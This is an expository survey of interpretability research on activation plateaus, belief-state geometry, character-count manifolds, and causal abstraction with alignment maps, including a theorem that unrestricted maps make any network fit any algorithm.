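Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, looked for plateaus, regions where small changes to a hidden state barely affect the output. Their reason was a theory that if a network stores more features than its hidden state has dimensions, the features overlap and disturb one another, so later layers have to suppress small disturbances. They took the last token's hidden state in an early layer of GPT-2 small and rotated it in a random direction without changing its length. The model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. When they started from random artificial states with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the predictions changed immediately. Heimersheim warned that the result might mean only that GPT-2 behaves strangely on unfamiliar states.

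Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, replaced the last token's hidden state after the first layer with 50 linear mixtures of the states from two real prompts, and measured how far the final hidden state moved. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very". As the mixture shifted from one prompt to the other in Qwen2-0.5B, the final state hardly moved at first, then jumped, then hardly moved again. For prompts with similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the distance grew almost linearly.

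They repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was sharper in larger models and became sharper during training. In models with random weights the curve was nearly straight, so plateaus come from training, not from the architecture. Janiak's group saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

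The group inferred that "mist" and "dust" fall in the same stable region. If so, moving around inside the region still changes the output in proportion, unlike with a digital 0. These changes may be small, because the curves give each change as a share of the total for that pair, but they aren't zero. The contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts was also weaker in the larger Qwen2 models.

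### What can imitate a plateau

The last step of a language model can produce a plateau by itself. Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, and the second token's score minus the first's rises steadily from −20 to 20. After the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, the second token's probability is 1.8% at 40% of the way and 98.2% at 60%. If one records only the most likely token, the output flips at the midpoint even if everything else changes smoothly. Janiak's group therefore measured the hidden state before the model computes its scores, and also checked that the difference in scores itself jumped.

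Normalization can have a similar effect because it gives every hidden state a standard length, leaving mostly the direction to matter. A straight line between two nearly opposite states passes close to zero, where the direction changes quickly. If the states are equally long and 170° apart, the direction has turned by only 19° when 40% of the line is covered, but by 151° at 60%. For states 90° apart the effect is mild, and the direction has turned by 34° and 56° at the same points.

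In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) avoided most of this problem by rotating from one state to the other instead of following a straight line. They also compared GPT-2 Large with a version that has no normalization, and the curves were almost identical. This is good evidence that plateaus don't need normalization, though the altered model started from the original model's weights and may have inherited plateaus that normalization had helped create. The plateaus disappeared when they held the outputs of the feed-forward networks constant along the path, but holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. Each layer flattened the plateaus a little more and sharpened the boundary, as one would expect if every layer pulls states back slightly. Some pairs of prompts showed no plateau at all.

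The choice of baseline can also create an apparent effect. Heimersheim and Mendel reported that pushing an internal state towards another real state changes the predictions sooner than pushing it in a random direction. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, by Lee and Heimersheim, later introduced a better set of random directions, and Heimersheim now thinks the old baseline may explain much of the difference.

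### Correction towards a point or towards a curve

A plateau around a state doesn't prove that the state is discrete, because a network that stores a continuous variable can produce one too. Suppose a network's natural states lie on a circle and later layers return any nearby state to the closest point on it. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random push points almost entirely away from the circle, so the later layers undo it. This creates plateaus in nearly every direction. But a push along the circle moves the state to another natural position, where it stays. Moving in a straight line between distant points on the circle even produces a jump, by the same calculation as for normalization. Testing whether the variable is discrete therefore requires moving along the path that the natural states occupy.

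Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, acknowledge that a return to such a surface could explain plateaus. Their own experiment tested whether models treat certain directions as special. They found directions for concepts such as gender by comparing prompts like "He ran home" and "She ran home", and measured how far they could push a state in each direction before its plateau ended. They then pushed in mixtures of two directions and described the results with an exponent p. If each direction counts equally, an equal mixture has to go

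2^(1/2 − 1/p)

times as far as either direction alone. With p = 2 the factor is 1, so only the overall size of the push matters. If each concept had its own independent threshold, like a separate bit, p would be infinite and the mixture would have to go 41% further.

Across six models, including Gemma-2-9B, concept directions typically had an exponent of about 2.3, which corresponds to going 5% further, while random directions had an exponent of about 2. Concept directions therefore differ from random ones, but the models are much closer to having no separate thresholds than to having independent ones. The true effect may be larger, because the directions are only estimates. In a small artificial network with known features, the exponent was 3 to 3.4 for the correct directions but fell to 2.3 to 2.6 for moderately inaccurate ones.

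The strongest evidence for separate regions comes from Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They rotated states in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models and measured how quickly the state a few layers later moved in response. Two natural states usually lay in separate basins, with a barrier between them where the later state moved quickly and a basin on either side where it moved more slowly. Artificial states with the same mean and covariance usually shared one basin. Barrier height distinguished natural pairs from artificial ones with a score of 0.94 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

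Finlayson's group also found separate basins for English, Chinese and Greek text in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a fixed vector to the states of English text usually makes the model continue in Chinese. With the vector's strength tuned in advance, the model produced a non-Chinese token 8.2% of the time on web text. Adjusting each push to land at the calmest point of the neighboring basin lowered this rate to 6.6%. Using the best possible strength for each case would have lowered it to 3.9%, so the basins matter, but their calmest point isn't always the best target. In another model, pushing the state of a single token into a "refusal" basin made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue.

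A language is a category, so one would expect separate basins. The experiments don't show that the rest of the hidden state is also discrete. Finlayson's group expects a more complicated picture for very similar states, such as those of one word in slightly different contexts, which may lie on a continuous surface.

### Probabilities over the states of a hidden machine

Predicting the output of a machine with only a few states can require a continuous internal state. Suppose a machine is in state X or Y. It prints "a" with probability 0.8 in X and 0.2 in Y, and "b" otherwise. After each letter it switches state with probability 0.1. An observer sees only the letters and starts with a 50% probability for X. An "a" raises this to 80%, and accounting for the possible switch lowers it to 74%. A second "a" would raise it to 92%, while a "b" would lower it to 42%. Other sequences lead to other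 probabilities, so the best predictor must track a number between 0 and 1.

This probability distribution is the observer's belief state. For a machine with three states, it corresponds to a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty that the machine is in a particular state. For more states, the triangle becomes a higher-dimensional shape called a simplex.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a small transformer on the output of a three-state machine called Mess3, whose belief states form a fractal pattern in a triangle. They fitted a linear map from the network's final hidden state, a vector of 64 numbers, to the three probabilities. The map reproduced the fractal, including on data they had not used to fit it. When they shuffled the belief states among the hidden states before fitting, the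 map sent every point to the center of the triangle, so the fitting procedure had not created the pattern.

A second machine had 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next letter. Distances between the beliefs in the network matched distances between the true beliefs well (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but matched distances between next-letter predictions poorly (0.31), so the network kept information it didn't need to predict the next letter. The beliefs could be read only from all layers together. This machine is weaker evidence for a continuum than Mess3 because the current belief and the next letter determine the next belief, so 36 labels satisfy closure exactly.

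Shai's group did not test whether the networks used these beliefs. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) did so in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, using six pretrained language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Each prompt contained 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden machines. At the best layer, linear maps recovered the belief states with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. The researchers then altered the hidden states at the last ten positions to encode a different belief. When they did this in the last third of the layers, the model's predictions moved close to those the new belief implies. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect.

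These results support the view that the models use a continuous variable, since the inserted beliefs were probabilities and the predictions followed them. But a belief state also determines the probabilities of the next letter, and the inserted beliefs may have affected the output only through those probabilities. The high R² also comes partly from another source, because the belief states were often fairly readable even when the prompt's letters had only short-range patterns. When the group changed beliefs in early layers, later layers tended to restore the original prediction, so a network can correct errors in a continuous variable too.

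The evidence from ordinary text is weaker. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a model trained on text influenced by a hidden variable with eight states. A linear map could recover the belief states, but the R² was only about 0.08 higher than for a control model that had seen the eight states just as often. The paper attributes this gap to the trained model's knowledge of how one state constrains the next. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for simplexes without knowing the hidden variable in advance and found 13 candidates. Features can form a simplex without encoding beliefs, so Levinson checked whether a point's position in the simplex predicted more than any single feature did. This advantage was highly significant near the corners for only three candidates, and in the interior for four.

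### Character counts on a curve

A line of text contains a whole number of characters, but a language model can represent that count as a point on a continuous curve. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of fixed width. If a line has room for 50 characters and already has 42, "tin" fits but "aluminum" doesn't, because it needs nine characters, including the space before it. The model has to count the characters so far, infer the width from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word.

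For each count from 1 to 150, the group averaged the hidden states after an early layer. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation between them. The group also found ten features, each active over a range of counts, such as 35–55 or 45–65. For most counts, two features are active, and their relative strengths give the count's position between them.

The counts lie along a curve in six dimensions, even though a linear readout predicted them with an R² of 0.985. Gurnee's group argues that a single dimension would make neighboring counts too hard to tell apart, while a separate dimension for each of 150 counts would use too much space. The curve is a compromise between the two. Classifiers trained to recognize each count were typically off by about five characters, so the model doesn't separate 42 from 43 as a digital counter would.

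Averages alone can't show that a code is continuous. If half the states at a count of 50 were at one point and half at another, their average would fall between the two points, where there are no states. Interventions are evidence that the model uses the curve. Replacing the six-dimensional part of a state with the average for another count changed where the model broke the line. Removing that part had a large effect only when the next token was a line break.

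The later steps turn this continuous code into a discrete decision. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up with the curve for the line width at a particular distance from the end of the line. The model then places the remaining space and the next word's length in almost perpendicular directions, where a flat boundary separates "break" from "continue". Gurnee's group regards the ten features and the curve as two descriptions of the same representation. The features help trace which quantities depend on which, and the curve makes it easier to understand how the model compares two counts.

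HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026) uses open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, to repeat part of Anthropic's study, and its results partly differ. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* compares several models and finds that size alone doesn't determine how well a model places line breaks.

### Results that would favor each view

The two views make different predictions for pushes along the path of natural states, but not for pushes away from it.

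| Measurement | If the variable is discrete | If it is continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Natural states along the path | separate groups with gaps | no gaps |
| Small push along the path | later layers undo it | the change lasts |
| Value halfway between two natural ones | same result as one of the two | intermediate result |
| Small push away from the path | later layers may undo it | later layers may undo it |

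Gaps between a network's natural states don't necessarily mean that its code is discrete. If the letters from a hidden two-state machine nearly always reveal its state, the network's beliefs about that state stay close to 0 or 1 and form separate groups, even if the network could represent any probability. Inserting a belief of 50% would distinguish the two cases, because a network with a continuous code would give predictions midway between those for the two states, while a network with a discrete code would give the predictions for one state or the other.

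A line break either happens or doesn't, so a sharp change in the final output is weak evidence about how the model represents the count. To test the representation more directly, researchers could move a state along the curve from 35 to 45 in small steps and measure the model's estimate of the remaining space in a middle layer. A steady decrease would favor a continuous code, while sudden drops between flat stretches would favor a discrete one.

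## Causal abstraction as a test of whether a network implements an algorithm

Moving a hidden state along its natural path can show whether a variable takes discrete values, but an algorithm also needs rules that connect its variables. Causal abstraction tests those rules by overwriting parts of the hidden state.

### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of variables and mechanisms. Each variable has a set of possible values, and its mechanism computes its value from those of other variables. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) use the example of a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. A person might first compute S = x + y and then add z. As a causal model, this algorithm has three input variables, an intermediate variable S and an output.

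An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism, in the simplest case with a constant. An interchange intervention sets a variable on one input, the base input, to the value it takes on another, the source input. On the base input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the output is 6. On the source input (4, 5, 6), S is 9. Running the algorithm on the base input with S set to 9 gives 9 + 3 = 12.

A neural network is a causal model too, with one variable for each activation. Call the network L and the algorithm H. A map τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and a map ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

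τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. L_i is the network after the intervention, and Run gives the values of all the variables once the computation has finished. One can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the intervention first and run the algorithm, and the result must be the same.

Closure has the same form, but it applies to the state as a whole and doesn't cover changing one part while leaving the rest alone. Suppose the adding network stores x + y in two places and later layers read only one. In every ordinary run, the unused copy plus z equals the output, so labels based on the unused copy satisfy closure for all the states that occur. But overwriting that copy doesn't affect the output, while changing S in the algorithm does, so the causal condition rules out the unused copy as the location of S. A probe (a classifier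 trained to read a variable from hidden states) would find x + y in both places. Geiger, Lu and colleagues use a similar network to argue that probes can't establish what role a representation plays.

### The hierarchical equality network

In the simplest kind of abstraction, called constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of network variables, and the groups don't overlap. For each group, a map takes the values of the network variables and gives the value of the algorithm's variable. Activations that belong to no group have no counterpart in the algorithm.

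Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate this with the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists have used to study abstract thought in children and animals. The input is two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. An obvious algorithm checks whether the first pair matches (B1) and whether the second pair matches (B2), then whether B1 and B2 are equal.

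Their example is a small hand-built network, here with four binary inputs, A1 to A4. The four units of its first hidden layer are

max(0, A1 − A2), max(0, A2 − A1), max(0, A3 − A4), max(0, A4 − A3)

The first two add up to p = |A1 − A2| and the last two to q = |A3 − A4|, so p and q are 0 for a matching pair and 1 otherwise. The second hidden layer contains max(0, p − q), max(0, q − p), p and q. The output adds these four values with the weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99 and replaces a negative result with zero:

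y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q)

The answer is "yes" if y is 0 and "no" if it is positive. The last two weights must be negative, as they are in the original version by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues. If they were +0.99, two mismatched pairs would give 1.98 and the wrong answer, "no".

In the proposed alignment, B1 corresponds to the first two units of the first hidden layer and B2 to the other two. A pair matches if its two units are equal. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the algorithm. The table shows a base input, a source input, and the base input after an interchange intervention that copies the values of the first two units from the source.

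| | Base (1, 0, 1, 1) | Source (0, 0, 1, 0) | Base with B1 from source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Second hidden layer | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Output y | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Network's answer | no | no | yes |
| First pair matches (B1) | no | yes | yes |
| Second pair matches (B2) | yes | no | yes |
| Algorithm's answer | no | no | yes |

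The network's answer is "no" for both inputs but "yes" after the intervention, as the algorithm predicts. The intervention therefore combined the first pair's result from one input with the second pair's result from the other, rather than only carrying over the source's answer. Since p and q can each only be 0 or 1, there are four combinations to check, and the network's answer matches the algorithm's on all of them.

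The match is exact only for values that the inputs can produce. Suppose a researcher sets the first two units to 0.001 and 0, which no binary input does. Then y is 0.00001 if the second pair matches and 0.00801 if it doesn't, so the answer is "no" either way. In the algorithm, the answer always depends on the second pair, so neither value of B1 describes this state. The definition allows the map from units to values to leave such states unlabeled. Interchange interventions never create these states, because they copy only values that some input produces. A perfect result on interchange interventions is therefore weak evidence that the network's code is discrete, and testing intermediate values requires a different experiment.

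### Variables spread across neurons

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own neurons. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show the difficulty with a network that outputs 1 only if both of its binary inputs, x1 and x2, are 1. Its two hidden neurons contain the inputs rotated by 20°, so each neuron depends on both:

n1 = 0.940 x1 + 0.342 x2
n2 = −0.342 x1 + 0.940 x2

The output layer undoes the rotation, adds x1 and x2, and outputs 1 if the sum is 2. The base input (1, 0) has hidden values 0.940 and −0.342, and the source input (0, 1) has hidden values 0.342 and 0.940. Replacing x2 in the base with its value from the source should give (1, 1) and the output 1. But copying the second neuron's value from the source gives a sum of 1.77 and the output 0. The intervention works if one rotates the base's hidden values back to (1, 0), replaces the second number with 1, and rotates the result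 forward to 1.282 and 0.598.

The rotation is an alignment map, an invertible function that expresses the hidden state in other coordinates. In the theory, rewriting a causal model in this way is called a translation. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system.

How much this requires depends on which translations one allows. Another of their examples is a circuit with two intermediate variables, D1 and D2. D1 records whether the first pair matches, and D2 is the final answer, computed directly from all four inputs. The output copies D2, so overwriting D1 alone has no effect. Yet an invertible map turns this circuit into the algorithm with B1 and B2. It sets B1 to D1, and B2 to "yes" if D1 and D2 are equal and "no" otherwise. To change B1 without changing B2, one then has to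 change both D1 and D2.

Many people would hesitate to say that this circuit uses the result for the first pair. Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to count it as an implementation because the translated interventions give complete control over the output, but they don't think every implementation is a good explanation. The difference matters for composition because later layers in the hand-built network use the results for the two pairs, while in this circuit the use of B1 appears only after the translation. Anyone who claims that a network implements an algorithm therefore has to state which maps they allow, especially since unrestricted maps can fit almost any algorithm to almost any network.

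### Distributed alignment search

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, a method for finding a suitable rotation, and presented it as an improvement on trying alignments by brute force. The researcher chooses an algorithm, one of its variables, a layer of the network, and the number of dimensions k that the variable might occupy. The search starts from some rotation of that layer's hidden state and repeats the following steps for many pairs of inputs.

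1. Run the algorithm on the base input with the variable set to its value from the source input, and record the output.
2. Run the network on both inputs up to the chosen layer and rotate both hidden states.
3. Copy k coordinates from the source state to the base state, rotate the result back, and run the remaining layers.
4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent so that the network's output moves closer to the algorithm's.

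The network's weights stay fixed throughout. The researcher then measures the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output is the one the algorithm predicts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a score of 1 for every variable means that the interventions have the same effects in the network and the algorithm. The final measurement should use new pairs of inputs, because a fitted rotation may depend on chance features of the pairs used to find it.

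An accuracy well above zero may not be evidence that the network implements the algorithm. In hierarchical equality with random binary inputs, the base and source agree on B1 half the time, and in those cases the algorithm predicts no change. Copying a part of the state that the network ignores would therefore score 50%. Choosing k is also difficult because the original method requires a manual search. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presents a version called Boundless DAS, which learns how many coordinates to copy by giving each one a weight between 0 and 1.

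In a network trained on hierarchical equality, the search found perfect alignments between parts of the rotated hidden state and the variables that record whether a pair matches. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, looking for these variables in separate sets of neurons had failed, but rotating a hidden layer was enough to find them.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* also reports a perfect alignment for a second task, in which a variable records whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "animal". However, the part of the state that seemed to store entailment could be broken down into representations of the two words. Copying both words also copies the relation between them, even if the network computes that relation only in a later layer. A perfect alignment therefore doesn't prove that the network has already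 computed the relation. For hierarchical equality, the part that stored "same" or "different" could not be broken down into representations of the two objects. This is good evidence of composition, because the network had replaced the objects with a new quantity that later layers used, but it comes from a network trained on a single artificial task.

Earlier, Geiger, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a transformer language model, to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences contained several quantifiers and negations, such as "every baker eats no bread". The team's algorithm for this task compares matching phrases in the two sentences and then combines the results. BERT reached 88% accuracy, and interchange interventions suggested that it partly followed the algorithm. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, reached only 46% and showed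 no such structure. The BERT result supports composition, but the comparison with the LSTM doesn't establish that the method can distinguish two successful networks that work differently. The LSTM couldn't do the task, so it was unlikely to contain an algorithm for it.

### Nested descriptions and rival ones

A network can have several exact abstractions at once. The hand-built equality network computes the numbers p and q and compares them. Merging their values into "match" and "no match" gives the algorithm with B1 and B2. Dropping B1 and B2 leaves a description with only the four inputs and the answer. All three descriptions are true of the network, and the second and third are each an abstraction of the one before. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that this holds generally, because applying two exact abstractions in sequence gives another exact abstraction.

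Their example of bubble sort makes the same point about a process of refinement. Bubble sort, which swaps neighbors that are in the wrong order, turns 3, 2, 1 into 2, 1, 3 after one pass through the list and into 1, 2, 3 after two. The most detailed causal model has a variable for every comparison. A coarser one has only the list after each pass, and the coarsest has only the original list and the sorted one. The coarsest model has no variable for the list after the first pass, so it can't predict what happens if someone changes that list, and it doesn't contradict the more detailed models, which can.

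Two descriptions conflict when they predict different results for the same intervention. Suppose one researcher claims that one part of the adding network stores x + y, and another claims that it stores y + z. With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, copying this part should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 if the first is right and 1 + 5 + 6 = 12 if the second is, so this pair of inputs can't settle the disagreement. With (4, 5, 9) as the source, the predictions are 12 and 15, and at most one of the researchers can be right. Researchers therefore have to test inputs on which the competing algorithms disagree, because high accuracy on randomly chosen inputs may hide failures on those inputs.

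Algorithms can also share a coarse description and differ in the details. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, built transformers that use six different algorithms to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list and compare it with the expected sequence, and two use counting to detect duplicates. They made 100 variants for each algorithm, all at least 96% accurate, and measured how hard it was to tell the networks for two algorithms apart by their hidden states. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting. One network can fit both "sorts the list" and "sorts it in descending order", while "sorts the list" and "counts duplicates" are rival claims about the same level. The measure compares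 hidden states rather than intervening on them, so it can suggest that two networks use different algorithms without identifying either one.

### Refinement as a causal model

The variables in a causal model don't have to be discrete, so a refining process can be a causal model too. In Newton's method for finding the square root of a, for example, the variables are a and the successive estimates, and the mechanism averages the last estimate x with a/x to get the next one.

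Suppose a three-layer network computes square roots, and we want to know whether it uses Newton's method. The base run has a = 2, the source run has a = 9, and both start from an estimate of 1. If the network uses Newton's method, the estimates after the first layer should be 1.5 and 5. Copying the 5 into the base run while leaving a = 2 in place should then give 2.7 after the second layer and 1.72 after the third. If the network instead takes the logarithm of a, halves it and exponentiates the result, copying the logarithm after the first layer gives 3, the source's answer. If the network doesn't use the copied value, the output stays at 1.414. The experiment therefore distinguishes refinement from composition, and both from an unused representation.

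The test works less well in a deeper network. With six layers, Newton's method has five steps left after the swap, enough to bring the estimate back to 1.4142. The network would give the same output if it ignored the copied part, so even a wrong alignment would get a high score. Researchers can avoid this by reading the estimate one layer after the swap, or by making the swap just before the last step, where Newton's method gives 1.83. Because the outputs are continuous, researchers also need to decide how close a match has to be.

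The claim that a network "refines its answer" isn't yet specific enough to test by causal abstraction because it doesn't give a mechanism. Greff's condition that the estimates are right on average, for example, concerns only runs without interventions. But one can still test a general prediction. If later layers correct an estimate using information about the input that remains elsewhere in the state, the effect of swapping in a different estimate should shrink from layer to layer. In a random walk, which can pass Greff's test, the difference introduced by the swap would stay the same size.

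However, a lasting effect doesn't rule out refinement. Suppose bubble sort is sorting 3, 2, 1, and after the first pass someone replaces the list with the one that pass produces from 9, 8, 7. The result is 7, 8, 9. Bubble sort improves the order at every step, but the list is its only copy of the input, so it can't undo the replacement. Researchers therefore need to know whether later layers can still access the original input before they interpret a lasting effect as composition.

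The same approach extends to continuous flows. The causal model then has one variable for the state at each layer, and it computes each state from the previous one by following the differential equation for the time that one layer represents. Swapping part of a state tests whether the network also follows the flow from states it doesn't usually reach, which measuring its ordinary paths can't show. For the network that squares its input twice, both the flow and the two-step algorithm would pass.

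## Why unrestricted mappings make every network implement every algorithm

If researchers may use any invertible alignment map, almost every network passes a causal abstraction test for almost every algorithm. Philosophers faced the same problem decades earlier, when they tried to explain why a computer performs computations and a rock does not.

### Rocks, walls and Chalmers's reply

On an early view, a physical system runs a program if some mapping takes the system's successive states to the program's states in the right order. Hilary Putnam, who had held this view in the 1960s, argued in 1988 that it implies that a rock runs any program of a simple kind. John Searle similarly argued that it implies that a wall runs a word processor.

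Suppose a rock warms up in the sun and passes through the physical states r1, r2, r3 and r4, while a program passes through A, B, A and B. If r1 and r3 count as A, and r2 and r4 count as B, the rock has gone through the program's states in the right order. If r1 and r2 count as A instead, and r3 and r4 count as B, the rock matches a program that passes through A, A, B and B. This method requires only that the rock is never in the same state twice.

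This mapping covers only what the rock actually did, not what it would have done if the program had received a different input. David Chalmers replied that an implementation has to match the program's causal structure. As Geiger, Harding and Icard explain, he described programs as automata whose state has several components. Each component needs its own part of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another as the program's rules require. For a program that adds decimal numbers, one part of the rock would have to hold the carry, and changing that part would have to change the next digit.

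Causal abstraction is a precise version of this requirement. Even with a causal requirement, the triviality arguments still apply to neural networks if the alignment map is unrestricted, though many people assumed they wouldn't.

### The theorem and its five assumptions

Sutter and colleagues prove that any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

1. The inputs are countable, which means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
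2. Different inputs produce different hidden states at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer is the network's clear first choice for at least one hidden state.
4. The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own coordinate, in the right order of layers, with at least one coordinate left over in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The second condition holds with probability 1 for transformers with random initial weights, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in language models with very large vocabularies, because their last layer may be unable to rank some tokens first, but this seems rare in practice. The theorem covers interchange interventions, including ones that copy values from earlier interchange interventions.

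The network that adds three numbers, here single digits x, y and z, illustrates the proof. Suppose the algorithm first computes S = x + y. The alignment map rewrites each hidden state so that every coordinate encodes the whole input, for example as 123 for the input (1, 2, 3). Such a map exists because there are more real numbers than inputs. Anyone can then get S by decoding the input from a single coordinate and adding its first two digits, even if the network never adds them.

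We now copy the coordinate for S from the source input (4, 5, 9) to the base input (1, 2, 3). The result has 459 in one coordinate and 123 in the others. No input produces this mixture, so the map can still send it to any unused hidden state. The algorithm gives 9 + 3 = 12, so we choose an unused state from which the network answers 12. When one answer clearly ranks first, a small enough change to the hidden state leaves it first, so infinitely many hidden states lead to each answer and an unused one is always available.

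A rival algorithm, which computes y + z first, predicts 1 + 14 = 15 for the same intervention. Another map sends the mixture to a hidden state that leads to 15. Both algorithms then pass perfectly, even on inputs where their predictions differ, because each has its own map.

In this construction, the map contains the right result for every intervention, and the network only converts a hidden state into an answer. The 1,000 possible inputs form 999,000 ordered pairs of different inputs, and the map needs a suitable entry for each pair. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting, because it requires perfect information about the network and its hidden states. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn such a map from a limited sample, or that a learned map will work on new inputs.

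Rounding does little to stop an unrestricted mapping from matching any network to any algorithm. The proof doesn't apply as it stands in bfloat16, because one coordinate can't hold a separate code for every text. But eight coordinates together allow 2^128 codes, far more than the number of texts in any experiment.

### Learned maps and untrained networks

To find out how much of this happens in practice, Sutter and colleagues trained alignment maps of different complexity. The simplest map copied individual neurons. The next was a rotation, as in distributed alignment search. The most flexible maps were invertible neural networks.

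The first task was hierarchical equality, which a three-layer network solved with over 99% accuracy. When the maps were rotations, interchange intervention accuracy for the usual algorithm was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which suggests that the network stores the results for the two pairs in its earlier layers. With ten-layer maps, the accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the network stores those results.

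The most flexible maps also reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on networks with random weights, which can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the network solves the task. High scores are still possible because the metric counts only runs with an intervention, and in those runs the map can supply the computation that the network lacks. As training went on, simpler maps reached higher scores.

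None of the maps worked for one algorithm, which copies the first object into a variable and then computes the answer in a single step. Accuracy stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing between two answers. Further tests suggested that the hidden states contain the first object, so Sutter and colleagues think their maps were too small to use it. A perfect map can therefore exist even if a given training method can't find it.

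The second task used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and sentences like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm has a single variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. With flexible maps, the algorithm aligned perfectly with randomly initialized models of all sizes. The two smaller models still couldn't do the task after training, yet the algorithm aligned with them too, though less well than before training. Since an untrained model can get a higher alignment score than a trained one, the score doesn't measure what the model has learned.

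The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. Eight-layer maps aligned almost perfectly with the model at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers did so only later, and rotations came close only in the fully trained model. A high score with a flexible map therefore reveals little, but the complexity of the simplest map that works may reveal something about the network. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a rotation can learn part of the task.

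The flexible maps scored low when the test sentences contained only names that were absent from the maps' training data. A map that had found a variable for the order of the names should have worked for any names.

### Implementation without explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but keep the broad definition of implementation. Even a contrived map specifies which changes to the hidden state will have the effects that the algorithm predicts. The changes are also modular, so a researcher can set one variable without changing the others. If explaining a system means being able to control it and answer questions about what would happen under different conditions, such a map is enough. They suggest reading the theorem's proof as a recipe for controlling a network, though often an impractical one.

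This control is real, but the algorithm contributes little to it. In the adding example, anyone with a list of hidden states and their answers can make the network answer 12 by inserting a hidden state that leads to 12, without mentioning S.

Their more important claim is that a true statement about implementation can be a poor explanation. Researchers usually want to predict what a system will do on untried inputs, how further training will change it, and how it will handle a task with vague boundaries, rather than explain a fixed list of inputs and outputs. Suppose a child can do hierarchical equality with shapes and faces. If she compares the objects within each pair and then compares the results, she should also succeed with arrows once she can tell up from down. The map in the proof doesn't support this prediction because it has no entries for arrows.

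For a prediction to work, the network itself has to assign the new objects to the algorithm's variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite experiments in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how a model would behave on variants of a task. For instance, if a model can determine whether a price lies between two numbers, it shouldn't matter whether the price is in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

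By this standard, the Pythia maps that failed on new names explain very little, whether or not we say the models implement the algorithm. The disagreement with Sutter and colleagues is thus largely about the word "implement", but it is also partly about the facts. Geiger, Harding and Icard stress how hard it was to learn the maps, even with multi-layer reversible networks. That difficulty matches the results for the algorithm that copies the first object, but not the perfect alignments with untrained Pythia models.

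### Parasite features

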